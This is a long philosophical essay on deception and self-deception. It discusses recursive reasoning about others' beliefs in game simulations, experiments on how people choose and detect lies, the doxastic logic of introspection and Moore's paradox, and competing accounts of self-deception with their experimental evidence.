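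People may also not reason at a fixed depth. If Ben keeps losing, he can think harder about what Ana is trying to do, which Alon and colleagues mention as a possible but demanding response. He could also learn what she intends without reconstructing her reasoning, for example if Clara tells him that Ana bluffs. But in the model, Ana's intention and her chain of beliefs belong to a single type, so if Ben cannot represent the chain, he misses the intention too.

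Deep reasoners also make mistakes. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, give the example of someone who waves to a friend in the street and gets no response because he hasn't seen her. She may conclude that he is ignoring her, or even that he followed her there to upset her by pretending not to notice. In their simulations, players who reason too deeply for their partners see trickery in sincere behaviour and lose money as a result, provided they believe that the behaviour is intentional. A modeller can correct this mistake by giving the deep player models of players at every lower depth. But a shallow player cannot be given models of deeper players without becoming deeper himself, since a Ben who acquires a model of a depth-1 Ana is by definition at depth 2. The remaining limit is close to a truism, that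 nobody can attribute to another person a thought that he cannot represent himself.

Ordinary lying also does not require the liar to reason through more levels of belief about belief than the person she deceives, although Alon and colleagues make this one of their four conditions for deception. Ben can imagine that Ana is lying about the report. She can still deceive him because he thinks it unlikely and has not seen the data, which she has.

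### Noticing without understanding

A shallow player may still notice that something is wrong. Alon and colleagues tested this in simulations of a twelve-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as offered. Otherwise, both get nothing.

The receiver, at depth 0, knows of three kinds of sender. One makes offers at random. The other two want to keep at least 0.1 and at least 0.5, respectively. Both open with low offers and raise them after a rejection, so the receiver holds out for better ones. It accepts every offer from a random sender because rejections do not affect that sender's later offers.

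A sender at depth 1 exploits this by imitating a random sender. It opens with a fairly high offer, which the two self-interested kinds of sender would hardly ever make, and then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver never becomes suspicious, because a random sender is equally likely to make any of the eleven possible offers, so a long run of low offers is as likely as any other sequence of the same length. On average, the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

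Alon and colleagues then gave the receiver two checks to run on each kind of sender it knows. In the first, the receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers from such a sender and compares how much a compression program shrinks them with how much it shrinks the real sequence. If a sender keeps repeating the same low offer, the real sequence shrinks more than the simulated ones. The second check is whether the receiver's total earnings fall within the range that such a sender would produce. If either check fails, the receiver permanently rules out that kind of sender. When no kinds are left, it rejects all further offers, which reduces its own earnings as well as the sender's.

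The deeper sender can predict all this, and in the simulations it adapted by varying its offers and making some higher ones to stay within the limits. With one pair of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. Without the checks, the receiver averaged about 0.1 a round against a deceptive sender. The best settings doubled this when the sender wanted to keep only 0.1, but other settings cut the receiver's reward by more than half. In the game with two matrices, a depth-1 Ana with a similar check notices that Ben's behaviour is odd and switches to the row with the better worst case, which happens to be the honest one, and both players end up with nothing.

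The checks also raise many false alarms. When the sender really was random, the receiver should have earned about 0.5 a round, but even with lenient settings it earned about 0.4. With strict settings it almost always ended up treating the random sender as an impostor. An alarm means only that none of the receiver's models fits. Alon and colleagues assume that only a difference in depth can cause a misfit, but acknowledge that a mistaken model or an innocent slip could also set off the alarm. Unexpected generosity could too, since the earnings check has both an upper and a lower limit. A shallow player with these checks can therefore tell that its partner is unusual, but not that the partner intends to deceive it.

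### Lying about marbles

Oey and colleagues studied how people choose their lies and detect those of others. In their first experiment, 212 students played 100 rounds, taking turns as sender and receiver. They thought they were playing another person, but the opponent was a computer. Both players saw a box of red and blue marbles. The sender drew ten, which the receiver could not see, and reported how many were red. If the receiver accepted the report, the sender earned a point for every red marble reported and the receiver a point for every blue one. If the receiver caught the sender lying, the sender lost 5 points and the receiver gained 5. A receiver who rejected a true report was penalised 5 points. For some participants the colours were reversed, so senders gained by reporting too few red marbles.

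Senders lied more often when the truth was worse for them, and they adjusted their lies to the proportion of red marbles in the box. When they had drawn five red marbles and earned points for red, their average lie was a report of 4.80 red marbles if 20% of the marbles in the box were red, 5.48 if half were, and 6.33 if 80% were. The lowest average is below five because Oey and colleagues counted every false report as a lie, including mistakes. Receivers also adjusted which reports they accepted. When they earned points for blue, the reports they were most willing to accept were 2.52, 3.61 and 4.59 red marbles for the same three boxes. When they earned points for red, and the sender therefore had a reason to report fewer, the figures rose to 5.36, 6.64 and 7.05.

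These results count against the idea that people just add a small, comfortable amount to the truth, because that amount would not depend on the box. They also count against the idea that liars expect receivers to guess at random, since such liars would always tell the biggest lie. But senders might have judged what was plausible from their own view of the box, without thinking about the receiver's view.

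The second experiment, with 258 students, separated the effects of what the sender and the receiver saw. The receiver saw only part of the box through a window, while the sender saw both the whole box and the part visible to the receiver. A sender might know, for example, that only 20% of the marbles were red but that the receiver saw 80% red. The size of the lies depended mainly on what the receiver saw (ω², roughly the share of variation explained, was 0.119, against 0.003 for what the sender saw). Senders also lied more often when the receiver saw mostly red marbles and so would find a high number easier to believe. However, their estimates of what the receiver believed were skewed somewhat towards what they saw themselves.

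Oey and colleagues conclude that both senders and receivers reason at two levels or more, and that the data do not establish an upper limit. The second experiment is good evidence that liars use beliefs about what the other person believes. It does not show that they also form the third-order belief involved in concealment, because a sender could choose a plausible number just by considering what the receiver thinks is in the box. Some people might also reason less deeply without this showing in the averages, and alternating between roles may have encouraged everyone to consider the other side.

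### When Ana has beliefs about Clara

Suppose that Clara, the observer, can reason to any depth. She can then represent whatever Ana believes about Ben and about Ben's beliefs about Ana. This avoids the problem of the receiver in the ultimatum game, whose list of possible senders left out the real one. But Clara still needs evidence to find out which of the possible hierarchies of belief is Ana's.

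Some of that evidence depends on what Ana believes about Clara. Let q be the statement that the colleague warned Ana of the delay before Monday, and suppose Ana lied. If she thinks Clara does not know about the warning (B_A ¬B_C q), she can say nobody told her and appear honestly mistaken. If she thinks Clara has read the message (B_A B_C q), she does better to admit the warning and say she expected to make up the time. To interpret either explanation, Clara has to know what Ana thinks Clara knows.

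Ana's type now includes probabilities for Clara's types, and Clara must know those probabilities too. Mertens and Zamir's result means that this circularity is consistent, but it does not give the probabilities. They can also change while Clara investigates. If she asks Ana about the colleague's message, Ana learns that Clara knows there was one and will take that into account in her next answer. Clara would avoid this difficulty only if Ana had no idea that anyone was investigating.

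## Being wrong about one's own beliefs, desires and intentions

When Clara asks Ana what she believed on Monday, Ana can only say what she thinks she believed, even if she is sincere. Her answer comes from her self-model, which is everything she believes about her own beliefs, desires, intentions and future actions. If the self-model is wrong, Ana will misinform Clara without lying.

The Ana who avoided her colleague's messages but kept her weekend free may be in this position. She may believe both that the report will be on time and that it will be late (B_A p ∧ B_A ¬p). Or she may believe only that it will be late, while believing that she believes it will be on time (B_A ¬p ∧ B_A B_A p), so that her second-order belief does not match her first-order one.

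### Contradiction and mismatch

If Ana believes both p and ¬p, then in the possible-worlds picture she believes everything. Philosophers have proposed at least two ways to describe her more plausibly. David Lewis divided a person's beliefs into fragments, each with its own set of possible worlds (summarised in Caie's *Doxastic Logic*). Ana could believe p in the fragment that guides what she says and ¬p in the one that guides her weekend plans, without believing p ∧ ¬p in either. *Belief, Contradiction and the Logic of Self-Deception* (1990) instead proposes a "paraconsistent" logic of belief, in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement.

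The mismatch does not require either device, because ¬p is a statement about the report and B_A p is a statement about Ana, and both can be true. Clara could correctly believe both when Ana is honestly mistaken. Ana cannot be right about both, because if her beliefs are consistent and she believes ¬p, she does not believe p. But this only makes her belief that she believes p false. To exclude the mismatch, a logician has to assume something about introspection.

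### Why the standard principles exclude it

Suppose that Ana believes ¬p and believes that she believes p, and that her beliefs are consistent and closed under logical consequence. If negative introspection also holds, a contradiction follows:

1. She believes ¬p, so by consistency she does not believe p (¬B_A p).
2. By negative introspection, she believes that she does not believe p (B_A ¬B_A p).
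3. But she also believes that she does (B_A B_A p). She therefore believes a statement and its negation, which consistency forbids.

The proof from positive introspection needs one more assumption, that Ana takes her own beliefs to be consistent:

1. She believes ¬p, so by positive introspection she believes that she believes ¬p (B_A B_A ¬p).
2. She believes that she believes p. Since she takes her beliefs to be consistent, she concludes that she does not believe ¬p (B_A ¬B_A ¬p).
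3. Again she believes a statement and its negation.

This proof fails without the extra assumption. If Ana thought her own beliefs were inconsistent, she might believe that she believes both p and ¬p. She would satisfy positive introspection, and her actual beliefs could still be consistent.

The proof from negative introspection in Rieger (2015), *Moore's Paradox, Introspection and Doxastic Logic*, also gives the more general result B_A B_A p → B_A p. If someone's beliefs are consistent and satisfy negative introspection, then whenever she believes that she believes something, she does believe it.

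### A model in which it happens

If we drop both introspection principles, three worlds are enough to describe the mismatch: the actual world w and two others, v and u. Ana's arrows run from w to v, from v to u, and from u to itself. The report is late at w and v and on time at u.

| Statement | At w | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| B_A ¬p | True | Her arrow from w leads only to v, where p is false. |
| B_A B_A p | True | Two steps lead from w to u, where p is true. |
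| B_A B_A B_A p | True | A third step stays at u. |
| B_A B_A ¬p | False | At v she believes p, so she does not believe ¬p there. |
| B_A ¬B_A p | False | At v she does believe p. |

Every world has an arrow leaving it, so Ana's beliefs are consistent and she believes that they are. She is right about the report but wrongly believes that she believes p. Thinking about herself for longer would not help, because she still credits herself with believing p at the third order and every higher one.

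The last two rows show that both introspection principles fail, and the diagram shows why either principle would remove the mismatch. Positive introspection would require an arrow from w to u, so Ana would regard a punctual report as possible and would no longer believe ¬p. Negative introspection would require an arrow from v to itself, so at v she would no longer believe p, and at w she would no longer believe that she believes p.

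### Moore's sentence

G. E. Moore noticed something wrong with saying or believing "The sun is shining, but I don't believe it is", although this could easily be true. Philosophers call a sentence of the form p ∧ ¬B_A p omissive, because the speaker says she lacks a belief. The commissive version is p ∧ B_A ¬p, as in "The sun is shining, but I believe it isn't."

Neither sentence contradicts itself, but if Ana believes the omissive one, she believes p, which makes its second half false. Rieger finds it plausible that such beliefs are faulty for this reason. Such a sentence can be true, but not while the person it is about believes it, so if she believes it, she must have at least one false belief.

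Ana's mismatch consists of two beliefs that together make a commissive Moorean belief: "The report will be late, but I believe that it will be on time." In the model she believes this whole sentence, because both halves are true at v. A real person in Ana's position might never connect the two halves, and could then reassure Ben without noticing anything absurd. The logic cannot represent this possibility because it assumes that people always combine their beliefs.

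### The peculiar reasoner

In Raymond Smullyan's *Forever Undecided*, a book of logic puzzles, a reasoner is "peculiar" if she believes something and believes that she does not believe it (B_A p ∧ B_A ¬B_A p). Such a reasoner has a false belief about herself, but her beliefs can be consistent with each other unless she also satisfies positive introspection.

If Ana has the mismatch and takes herself to be consistent, she is peculiar about ¬p. She thinks that she believes p and wrongly concludes that she does not believe ¬p. But a person can be peculiar without the mismatch. Suppose Ana believes that the report will be late but thinks she has no opinion. Negative introspection does not exclude this, since it concerns only beliefs that she lacks, and she is right that she lacks the belief that the report will be on time. Positive introspection does exclude it. Rieger shows that a weaker principle,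 B_A ¬B_A p → ¬B_A p, is enough to rule out both of Moore's sentences as beliefs. Under this principle, anyone who believes that she does not believe something is right about that.

Smullyan doubts that a real person could be peculiar, but he describes how a careful reasoner might become so. On a certain island, knights make only true statements and knaves only false ones. A native tells a visitor, "You will never believe that I am a knight." The visitor accepts the rules of the island and is confident that he will never be peculiar. He reasons that if he ever believed the native was a knight, he would also believe the native's statement, and so would believe that he did not believe the native was a knight. That would make him peculiar, so he concludes that he will never believe the native is a knight. But this is what the native said, so the visitor now believes that the native is a knight,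 and also believes that he does not believe it. Smullyan advises anyone in this position to stop believing the rules of the island.

### Belief in belief

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "belief in belief" can mean thinking that a belief is worth having, or thinking that one has it. In the first sense, Ana might want to believe that the report will be ready (D_A B_A p) and know that she does not. *Belief In Belief*, a page on the online reasoning forum LessWrong, uses the second sense. It defines the phrase as a difference between the model of the world that a person claims and believes she has and the model that explains her actions and expectations. A typical sign is that she has an excuse ready before a test goes against her stated belief, because she already expects it to. Ana might show this by preparing an excuse to give Ben on Friday while she still insists that the report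 will be on time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, described a possible case in *No, Really, I've Deceived Myself*, an essay on Read the Sequences. He had talked for a few hours with a nominally Orthodox Jewish woman who had thought of herself as an atheist at school. She had then decided to act as if she believed in God, and she told him that over time she had come to believe. Yudkowsky thought she was wrong. She kept saying "I believe in God" and never "There is a God". When he asked why she was religious, she described how her belief helped her, not how God did. She also agreed that someone who only wanted the truth would not even think of God as a hypothesis.

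Yudkowsky thinks she does not believe that God exists (g) but believes that she believes it (¬B g ∧ B B g). She also believes that she has deceived herself. That belief is false too, at least about God, because deception requires success. Acting as a believer may still have given her a false belief about her own mind, though not the belief she set out to acquire. Yudkowsky thinks she would benefit anyway, much as from a placebo, because she sincerely expects the benefits she associates with believing.

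In *Belief in Self-Deception*, a second essay on the same site, he reports that she also told him, "I believe that people are nicer than they really are." He took this to mean that she believed people were not so nice, but believed that she believed they were. This is the same mismatch as Ana's. He then asked whether people consistently turned out worse than she expected. After a long silence, she repeated the question to herself.

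There are other ways to understand her. Religious people often say "I believe in God", and nobody normally takes this as a sign that they do not. Her remark about people may have meant only that her judgements tend to be too generous. Someone can sensibly think that some of her beliefs are false without being able to say which. Yudkowsky's question about surprise is a better test than her choice of words, because it concerns what she expects to happen, but she did not answer it. The evidence is also a single conversation, reported by someone who was arguing with her. It illustrates the pattern clearly but does not establish that she fits it.

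### Is introspection part of belief?

Some philosophers would say that the three-world model cannot describe anybody. Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, calls their theories constitutive. In some of these theories, a person's mental states depend on her having true beliefs about them, and in others, her believing that she is in a state depends on her really being in it.

Sydney Shoemaker defended a view of this kind by imagining George, a rational man who has the concept of belief but cannot introspect his own beliefs. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) set out the argument. George would see that Moore's sentences are absurd and avoid them. He would also see that he should answer "Do you believe that p?" the same way as "Is p true?" His behaviour would then never reveal his condition, so if the condition were possible, nobody could be sure that it wasn't normal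 for humans. Shoemaker concluded that it is impossible. *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox* (2003) objects that Shoemaker confuses introspective awareness with self-knowledge. The objection seems fair, since George might come to know his beliefs in some other way. George is also perfectly rational, unlike the Ana who leaves messages unopened.

Shoemaker's later statement of his view, *Self-Intimation and Second-Order Belief* (2012), covers only beliefs that are "available". A person is ready to assent to such a belief, reason from it and let it guide her behaviour. Ana's belief that the report will be late guides her plans for the weekend, but she would not assent to it if Ben asked. It is therefore not available, and she can have it without believing that she does.

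In *If You Believe You Believe, You Believe*, Baumann (2017) defends the stronger claim that nobody can falsely believe that she believes p. To think that she believes p, Ana must understand what a belief is, and so be aware of the question whether p is true. She can then accept p, reject it or leave it open. Rejecting it would mean thinking "I believe that p, but not p", and leaving it open would mean thinking "I believe that p, but it is unsettled whether p". Baumann says that both thoughts are impossible, because nobody can mistrust her own belief, so Ana must accept p. He allows the opposite error, having a belief while thinking one does not. His example is a man who laughs at the idea that his parents abandoned him when he was four, though therapy might uncover a repressed belief that they did.

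Baumann assumes that Ana combines her thought about herself with her thought about the report. He considers this plausible for thoughts that occur together, including unconscious ones, but a defender of the mismatch will say that Ana keeps the two apart. Even if Baumann is right, Ana may still believe that the report will be late. She would then believe both p and ¬p, which Baumann accepts is possible. His argument would then replace the mismatch with a contradiction, and Ana would still be in conflict.

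The usual defence of the introspection principles is that they are idealisations. Caie thinks it is a mistake to ask which logic is the true logic of idealised belief, because different idealisations suit different purposes. On this view, the proofs show only that a certain kind of ideal reasoner cannot have the mismatch, and Ana is not that kind of reasoner. Caie also distinguishes what an ideal reasoner would believe from what a rational person ought to believe. For example, an ideal reasoner would presumably believe that she was ideal, but a person who isn't ideal shouldn't believe that about herself.

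Negative introspection is a strange ideal. It implies that Ana believes, of every statement p, that if she believes p, then p is true. If she believes p, she accepts this conditional because she already accepts its conclusion. If she does not believe p, she believes that she does not, so she accepts the conditional because she thinks its condition is false. Smullyan calls such a reasoner "conceited". Rieger objects that an ideal but fallible believer should be aware that she can be wrong. He also doubts that poor introspection is irrational, and compares it to bad eyesight.

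Barnett, in *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore's Paradox*, likewise argues that Moore's paradox does not show that rationality requires people to know their own beliefs. He imagines someone who believes that his mother loves him, but whom psychologists tell that he does not believe it. Perhaps he should accept what they say, which would make him peculiar but not irrational. Barnett does not think the example settles the question, because logicians could equally mislead someone about what follows from his beliefs. Still, it makes peculiarity seem less strange than Smullyan thought, since other people's testimony about one's mind can mislead like any other evidence.

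### Desires

George can answer whether he believes p by considering whether p is true. Ana cannot find out whether she wants to be promoted just by considering whether promotion would be good for her, because she may think it would be and still not want it. Another set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare suggests a possible version of Moore's sentence for desire, in which the speaker calls going for a run "most desirable" but adds that she does not want to go. Many people could say this without absurdity.

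Let q be the statement that Ana gets the promotion. She may believe that she wants it when she does not (B_A D_A q ∧ ¬D_A q), perhaps because everyone around her wants one. If a colleague gets it instead and she is relieved, that is some evidence that she was mistaken, though she may have changed her mind. She may also want it while believing that she does not (D_A q ∧ B_A ¬D_A q), and discover her desire only when she notices that she resents the colleague.

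Neither error conflicts with the standard principles of belief. A model with two worlds shows this for the first formula. At the actual world Ana does not want the promotion, and her only arrow leads to a world where she does. That second world has an arrow back to itself. Her beliefs are consistent and both introspection principles hold, so although she is wrong about what she wants, she is never wrong about what she believes.

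### Intentions and forecasts

A false belief about one's own intention is harder to imagine, because people usually settle whether they intend to do something by deciding whether to do it. In the logic of Sakama and colleagues, whoever intends something believes that she intends it. That rules out unnoticed intentions, but she could still believe she has an intention that she lacks. Let f be the statement that Ana works on the report on Thursday. She believes she intends to do so (B_A I_A f). When a friend invites her to the beach that day, she accepts at once, without feeling that she is changing her plans. If intending involves commitment, as Bratman held, she probably never intended to work on the report (¬I_A f).

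"I'll work on it on Thursday" is also a self-forecast, a belief about her own future action (B_A f). If Ana says it sincerely and then does not work, the forecast was false, and it may have misled Ben as much as a lie would. This can happen in several ways:

- She intends to work and knows that she does, but on Thursday she falls ill. On Monday she was not wrong about her own mind at all.
- She only thinks that she intends to work. Her belief about her intention and her forecast are both false.
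- She really does intend to work, but she has had the same intention every Thursday this year and has always put the work off. She knows what she intends, and overestimates how likely she is to carry it out.

People can predict what they will do without intending to do it. The MIT notes give the example "I'll be there, but I don't intend to be there", which sounds absurd from someone accepting an invitation. But a prisoner could sensibly say it about a court hearing to which guards will take him. Similarly, Ana might predict that she will check her phone during a meeting even though she intends not to, and her prediction might also be wrong.

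Whether Ana's forecast is false depends on what happens after she makes it, so a complete list of her beliefs, desires and intentions on Monday would not tell Clara whether Ana will work on Thursday. If Ana does not work on Thursday, Clara still cannot conclude that Ana was wrong about herself on Monday. Clara would also need to know whether Ana had really made up her mind, what happened in between, and how often Ana had carried out such intentions before.

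## Three accounts of self-deception

Most people would say that the Ana who skimmed one warning about the data and left the next one unopened has deceived herself. She may believe that the report will be on time, only think that she believes it, or believe both that it will and that it won't. Each description has defenders, most of whom are trying to avoid two paradoxes that arise when the deceiver and the deceived in the usual definition of deception are the same person.

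### The two paradoxes

Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, distinguishes a static paradox, about the state of mind a self-deceiver is in, from a dynamic one, about how she could get into it. The static paradox runs as follows:

1. Whoever deceives someone into believing p believes ¬p herself.
2. The person she deceives comes to believe p.
3. In self-deception these are the same person, who therefore believes p and believes ¬p.
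4. She believes them at the same time.
5. Nobody can do that, so nobody deceives herself.

Step 4 needs its own argument, because Ana could believe ¬p on Monday, lose that belief on Tuesday and believe p by Wednesday.

The dynamic paradox concerns her plan:

1. Deceiving is always intentional. If Ana deceives herself about p, she intends to make herself believe p (I_A B_A p), although she thinks it false.
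2. People know what they are doing when they do it intentionally, so Ana knows that she is trying to give herself a false belief.
3. Nobody falls for a deception while knowing exactly what the deceiver is up to.
4. The person Ana wants to deceive is Ana, who does know, so the plan fails.

Supposing that the self-deceiver has no plan does not obviously help, because deceivers normally succeed by following one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), a minority of philosophers conclude that self-deception is impossible or that the idea is incoherent. The rest reject at least one premise of the argument for that conclusion.

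### Two beliefs and an intention

On the traditional account, Ana does to herself what the liar does to Ben:

B_A ¬p ∧ I_A B_A p ∧ B_A p

This separates self-deception from honest error, since her false belief is not an accident, and it explains why people blame self-deceivers. The message she has not opened provides a stronger argument, because it is hard to see why she would avoid that message, and no others, unless she knew roughly what was in it. The psychologists Harold Sackeim and Ruben Gur make this point in a commentary on Mele's article, asking how anyone can break off a line of thought at the right moment without recognising where it leads.

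Donald Davidson thought that the unwelcome belief helps motivate a person to acquire the opposite one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, he answered the static paradox by placing the two beliefs on either side of a boundary in the mind. As with Lewis's fragments, the person then never believes p ∧ ¬p. David Pears sometimes went further and treated the part behind the boundary as something like an agent. A boundary also answers the dynamic paradox if it hides the intention to deceive, because the deceived part of Ana then does not know what the deceiving part is doing.

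According to Van Leeuwen's *Self-Deception* (2013), a deceiving part of the mind would need to have the goal of deceiving, believe the truth, pass information to the rest of the mind and know what the rest already knows. Such a part would be nearly a second person, and Mark Johnston complained that Davidson made the self-deceiver look like a victim of multiple personality. The complaint fits Pears better, since Davidson denied that the boundaries he drew within the mind create several agents. But if the parts are not separate agents, it is less clear who intends to deceive whom.

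Defenders of the traditional account can reply that the hidden part need not be so elaborate. Some psychologists report that people pursue goals flexibly without being aware of them. If so, a hidden intention to deceive could use mental processes that already exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this research controversial and cites philosophers who doubt that it applies to self-deception.

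Roy Sorensen and others divide the self-deceiver by time instead. Suppose an official destroys the records of an illegal scheme and forges diary entries and e-mails to cover it up, expecting to forget what she has done. When investigators arrive a year later, she has forgotten, so she reads her own forgeries and concludes that she was never involved. She never believes both p and ¬p at the same time, and by the time her plan takes effect she no longer knows of it. Mele similarly describes a forgetful prankster called Ike, who falsely writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class that day and waits until he believes it.

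Such plans are clearly possible, but Robert Audi, another commentator on the article, would call Ike's result self-caused deception rather than self-deception. When Ike reads the entry, he is in the same state as anyone who trusts a convincing document, and nothing in his mind conflicts with what it says. Ana hasn't forged or forgotten anything, so her case is different from Ike's.

Gur and Sackeim (1979), in *Self-deception*, proposed four conditions as necessary and sufficient for self-deception:

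- The person holds two contradictory beliefs.
- She holds them at the same time.
- She is not aware of holding one of them.
- She has a motive for this lack of awareness.

If the hidden belief is ¬p, the third condition is roughly ¬B_A B_A ¬p (A does not believe that A believes ¬p), which conflicts with positive introspection. The fourth condition requires a motive but not an intention to deceive, so a person can meet all four conditions without fitting the full traditional pattern.

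### One belief and a bias

Sid is fond of Roz, a classmate with whom he often studies. Roz refuses to date him and reminds him that she has a steady boyfriend. Sid wants her to love him, and he decides that she is playing hard to get, so that he will keep trying and prove how much he cares. In this example of Mele's, Sid never believes that Roz does not love him, and he never sets out to fool himself. If r is the statement that Roz loves Sid, and his subscript is S, the pattern is

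¬r ∧ D_S r ∧ B_S r

The formula leaves out how the desire produced the belief. Mele supplies this in four conditions, which together are enough for someone to deceive herself in acquiring a belief:

- The belief is false.
- Her motives bias the way she treats evidence that bears on it, or seems to.
- This biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in a normal way and not through some freak chain of events.
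- The evidence she has supports the opposite belief more strongly.

The last condition is not necessary. Someone may avoid unwelcome sources so thoroughly that the evidence she has favours her false belief, and Mele would still count her as self-deceived.

Sid misreads evidence he has, and Ana avoids encountering some of hers. Other people let their attention drift from an unpleasant subject, or search hard for support and miss objections that are easy to find. A person can do some of these things on purpose without intending to deceive herself. Mele imagines Beth, a twelve-year-old whose father has died. She lingers over photographs of them playing together and turns her mind away from the times he left her behind to play ball with her brothers. She comes to believe, wrongly, that she was the person he loved most. She focuses on the happy memories because she enjoys them, not to give herself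 a false belief.

This deals with both paradoxes by rejecting their opening premises. In one ordinary sense, to deceive someone is just to cause them to believe something false. Mele once mistakenly told his son that the son's keys were on a desk. In that sense he deceived him, although he believed what he said and did not intend to mislead him.

There is good evidence that motives bias belief in this way. In a study by Ziva Kunda that Mele describes, 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine puts women at risk of a disease linked to breast cancer, then rated how convinced they were on a six-point scale. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were significantly less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy consumers were slightly more convinced. When another study described the hazards as modest, the difference between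 the two groups of women disappeared. It would be strange to suppose that the women who consumed a lot first found the article persuasive and then carried out a plan to find it less so. Still, as Krebs, Ward and Racine point out in their commentary, a case may have involved contradictory beliefs even if it could have arisen without them.

Audi thinks Mele's conditions miss a tension typical of self-deception, in which a person sincerely says p while knowing or truly believing ¬p at some level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ellen, who says she is doing well in biology. She never looks at her test results, hurries off when her teacher wants to talk about her grades, and ignores an e-mail headed "your class performance", which she dreads opening. She behaves like someone who knows her grades are bad.

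The reply is that a suspicion would have the same effect. Mele allows readers who prefer degrees of belief to take "believes that p" to mean a degree above 0.5. If Ana's degree of belief in p is 0.7, she believes the report will be on time, but it is still sensible to keep the weekend free. A 30% chance of bad news is also enough to make a message unpleasant to open, which partly answers Sackeim and Gur. The reply gets weaker as her behaviour gets more extreme. If Ana had already apologised to the client and hired someone to help the following week, a degree of belief of 0.7 would be hard to reconcile with those actions.

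William Talbott and José Luis Bermúdez also object that people want many things to be true but deceive themselves about only some of them, a difference that an intention would explain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mele's later work explains it by how much each possible mistake would harm the person. Parents whose son is accused of treason would suffer terribly if they wrongly thought him guilty, so they need a great deal of evidence before they believe it. His staff at the CIA might also like him to be innocent, but they would be in danger if they wrongly thought so. Bermúdez replies that people often do not deceive themselves even when this account would predict it. He is right, but appealing to an intention leaves a similar gap, because it does not explain why Ana formed the intention about this report and not about the last one.

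### A false belief about oneself

Ellen may be right about her grades and wrong about herself. Eric Funkhouser and Jordi Fernández defend an account of this kind, which revises what the self-deceiver's false belief is about. For Ana it reads

B_A ¬p ∧ ¬B_A p ∧ B_A B_A p

The introspection principles rule out this mismatch. The static paradox does not arise, because Ana never believes p. Her belief about the report guides what she does, and her belief about herself guides what she says. Patten and other critics think Mele's approach cannot explain cases in which words and actions seriously conflict. The dynamic paradox need not arise either, since a desire could distort Ana's view of her own mind just as one distorted Sid's view of Roz.

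Another argument for the revisionist account is that self-deception seems to require some ignorance of oneself. Richard Holton imagines someone who ignores evidence because it would undermine a belief she cherishes, and who readily admits doing so. He says she is wilfully ignorant but has not deceived herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mele answered such criticisms by adding a further sufficient condition, that the person wrongly regards her reasoning as properly directed. This gives her a false belief about herself, but it concerns how she reached her belief, not what she believes. Fernández finds the condition too demanding, since some self-deceivers never reflect on their reasons.

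The revisionist account has most trouble with actions that fit the welcome belief. Van Leeuwen describes a woman whose business is failing. She insists things are picking up, avoids her accountant, and takes out a loan she expects to repay from future profits. Her avoidance suggests she knows the truth, but people do not usually borrow money because of a belief they only think they have. Critics also object that if she never believes the business will recover, she is not deceived about it.

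A revisionist can reply to the second criticism that the deception, like the crime boss Maximilian's, concerns what the deceiver believes. The loan is harder to explain. A revisionist might say that she borrowed to keep up her picture of herself as confident, but it is simpler to suppose, as Mele would, that she believes in the profits and has doubts. His account fits her better, and the revisionist account fits people who say something but don't act on it. Funkhouser thinks the dispute is partly about which of these cases are typical. He has also suggested that when a person's behaviour and words conflict deeply enough, there may be no fact about which of the two things the person believes.

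### Failing to recognise one's own voice

To test their four conditions, Gur and Sackeim asked people to identify recorded voices, including their own. Each of the two experiments had 60 undergraduates. In the first, some participants misidentified voices. A person who did not recognise her own voice could still show the kind of electrical change in her skin that goes with recognising a voice. Gur and Sackeim concluded that at some level she had identified it correctly, and so held two contradictory beliefs. Other measures indicated that participants did not know they had made mistakes.

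The second experiment tested for a motive. Before the participants heard any voices, the experimenters gave some of them an experience of success and others one of failure. Those who had failed misidentified their own voices more often, and those who had succeeded misidentified other people's more often. Gur and Sackeim had predicted both results. This is fair evidence that self-esteem affects the errors, but it does not show how many beliefs lie behind each one, so they relied on the skin response for that.

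Mele doubts that the response indicates a belief. The skin may react to one's own voice at a lower threshold than even unconscious recognition requires. W. Douglas and K. Gibbins also found similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances. At most, then, a participant might believe that the voice is not hers and that it is familiar, and these beliefs are consistent. In *Voice recognition and self-deception* (1985), a reply to Sackeim and Gur, they argued that the results can be explained without self-deception.

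Sackeim and Gur answered that if only a person's own report can show what she believes, nobody could test for a belief she is unaware of. They also pointed to decades of research that uses bodily reactions to detect lies. The first point is a good reply to anyone who accepts only reports, but the comparison with lie detection helps them less. An examiner assumes that a suspect has a belief about where he was on the night of the crime, and uses his reactions to find out whether he is hiding it. In the voice experiment, researchers are trying to find out whether a second belief exists at all. Neither point removes the difficulty with the voices of acquaintances.

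### Cold water

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, studied 38 undergraduates, who held a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could bear. According to the Stanford University News Service, the cover story was that the study concerned how rapid temperature changes affect heart rate after exercise. The experimenters then told one group that people with the healthier of two types of heart can tolerate more cold water after exercise, and told another group that such people can tolerate less. The participants exercised and put their arms in again.

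Holding out longer cannot change what type of heart a person has, but most participants' tolerance shifted in the direction they had heard was healthy. Most denied trying to change it, while a minority admitted it.

Quattrone and Tversky adopted Gur and Sackeim's four conditions. They thought that many of those who denied trying also believed, without being aware of it, that they had tried. The motive is clear, because a result that someone has deliberately produced is no evidence about her heart, so she can enjoy the good news only if she doesn't notice that she produced it. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) models self-deception as a signal that a person sends to herself.

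Mele accepts that the participants tried and that most of the denials were sincere, but he sees no need for the hidden belief. He thinks it is enough that a participant wants a healthy heart and believes that a longer time (or a shorter one, in the other group) would be a sign of it. He compares her to a woman who enrols in law school because she thinks her parents would love her if she were a successful lawyer, but sincerely believes she is going only because she wants to practise law. The woman acts on her wish for their love without believing, at any level, that she is doing so.

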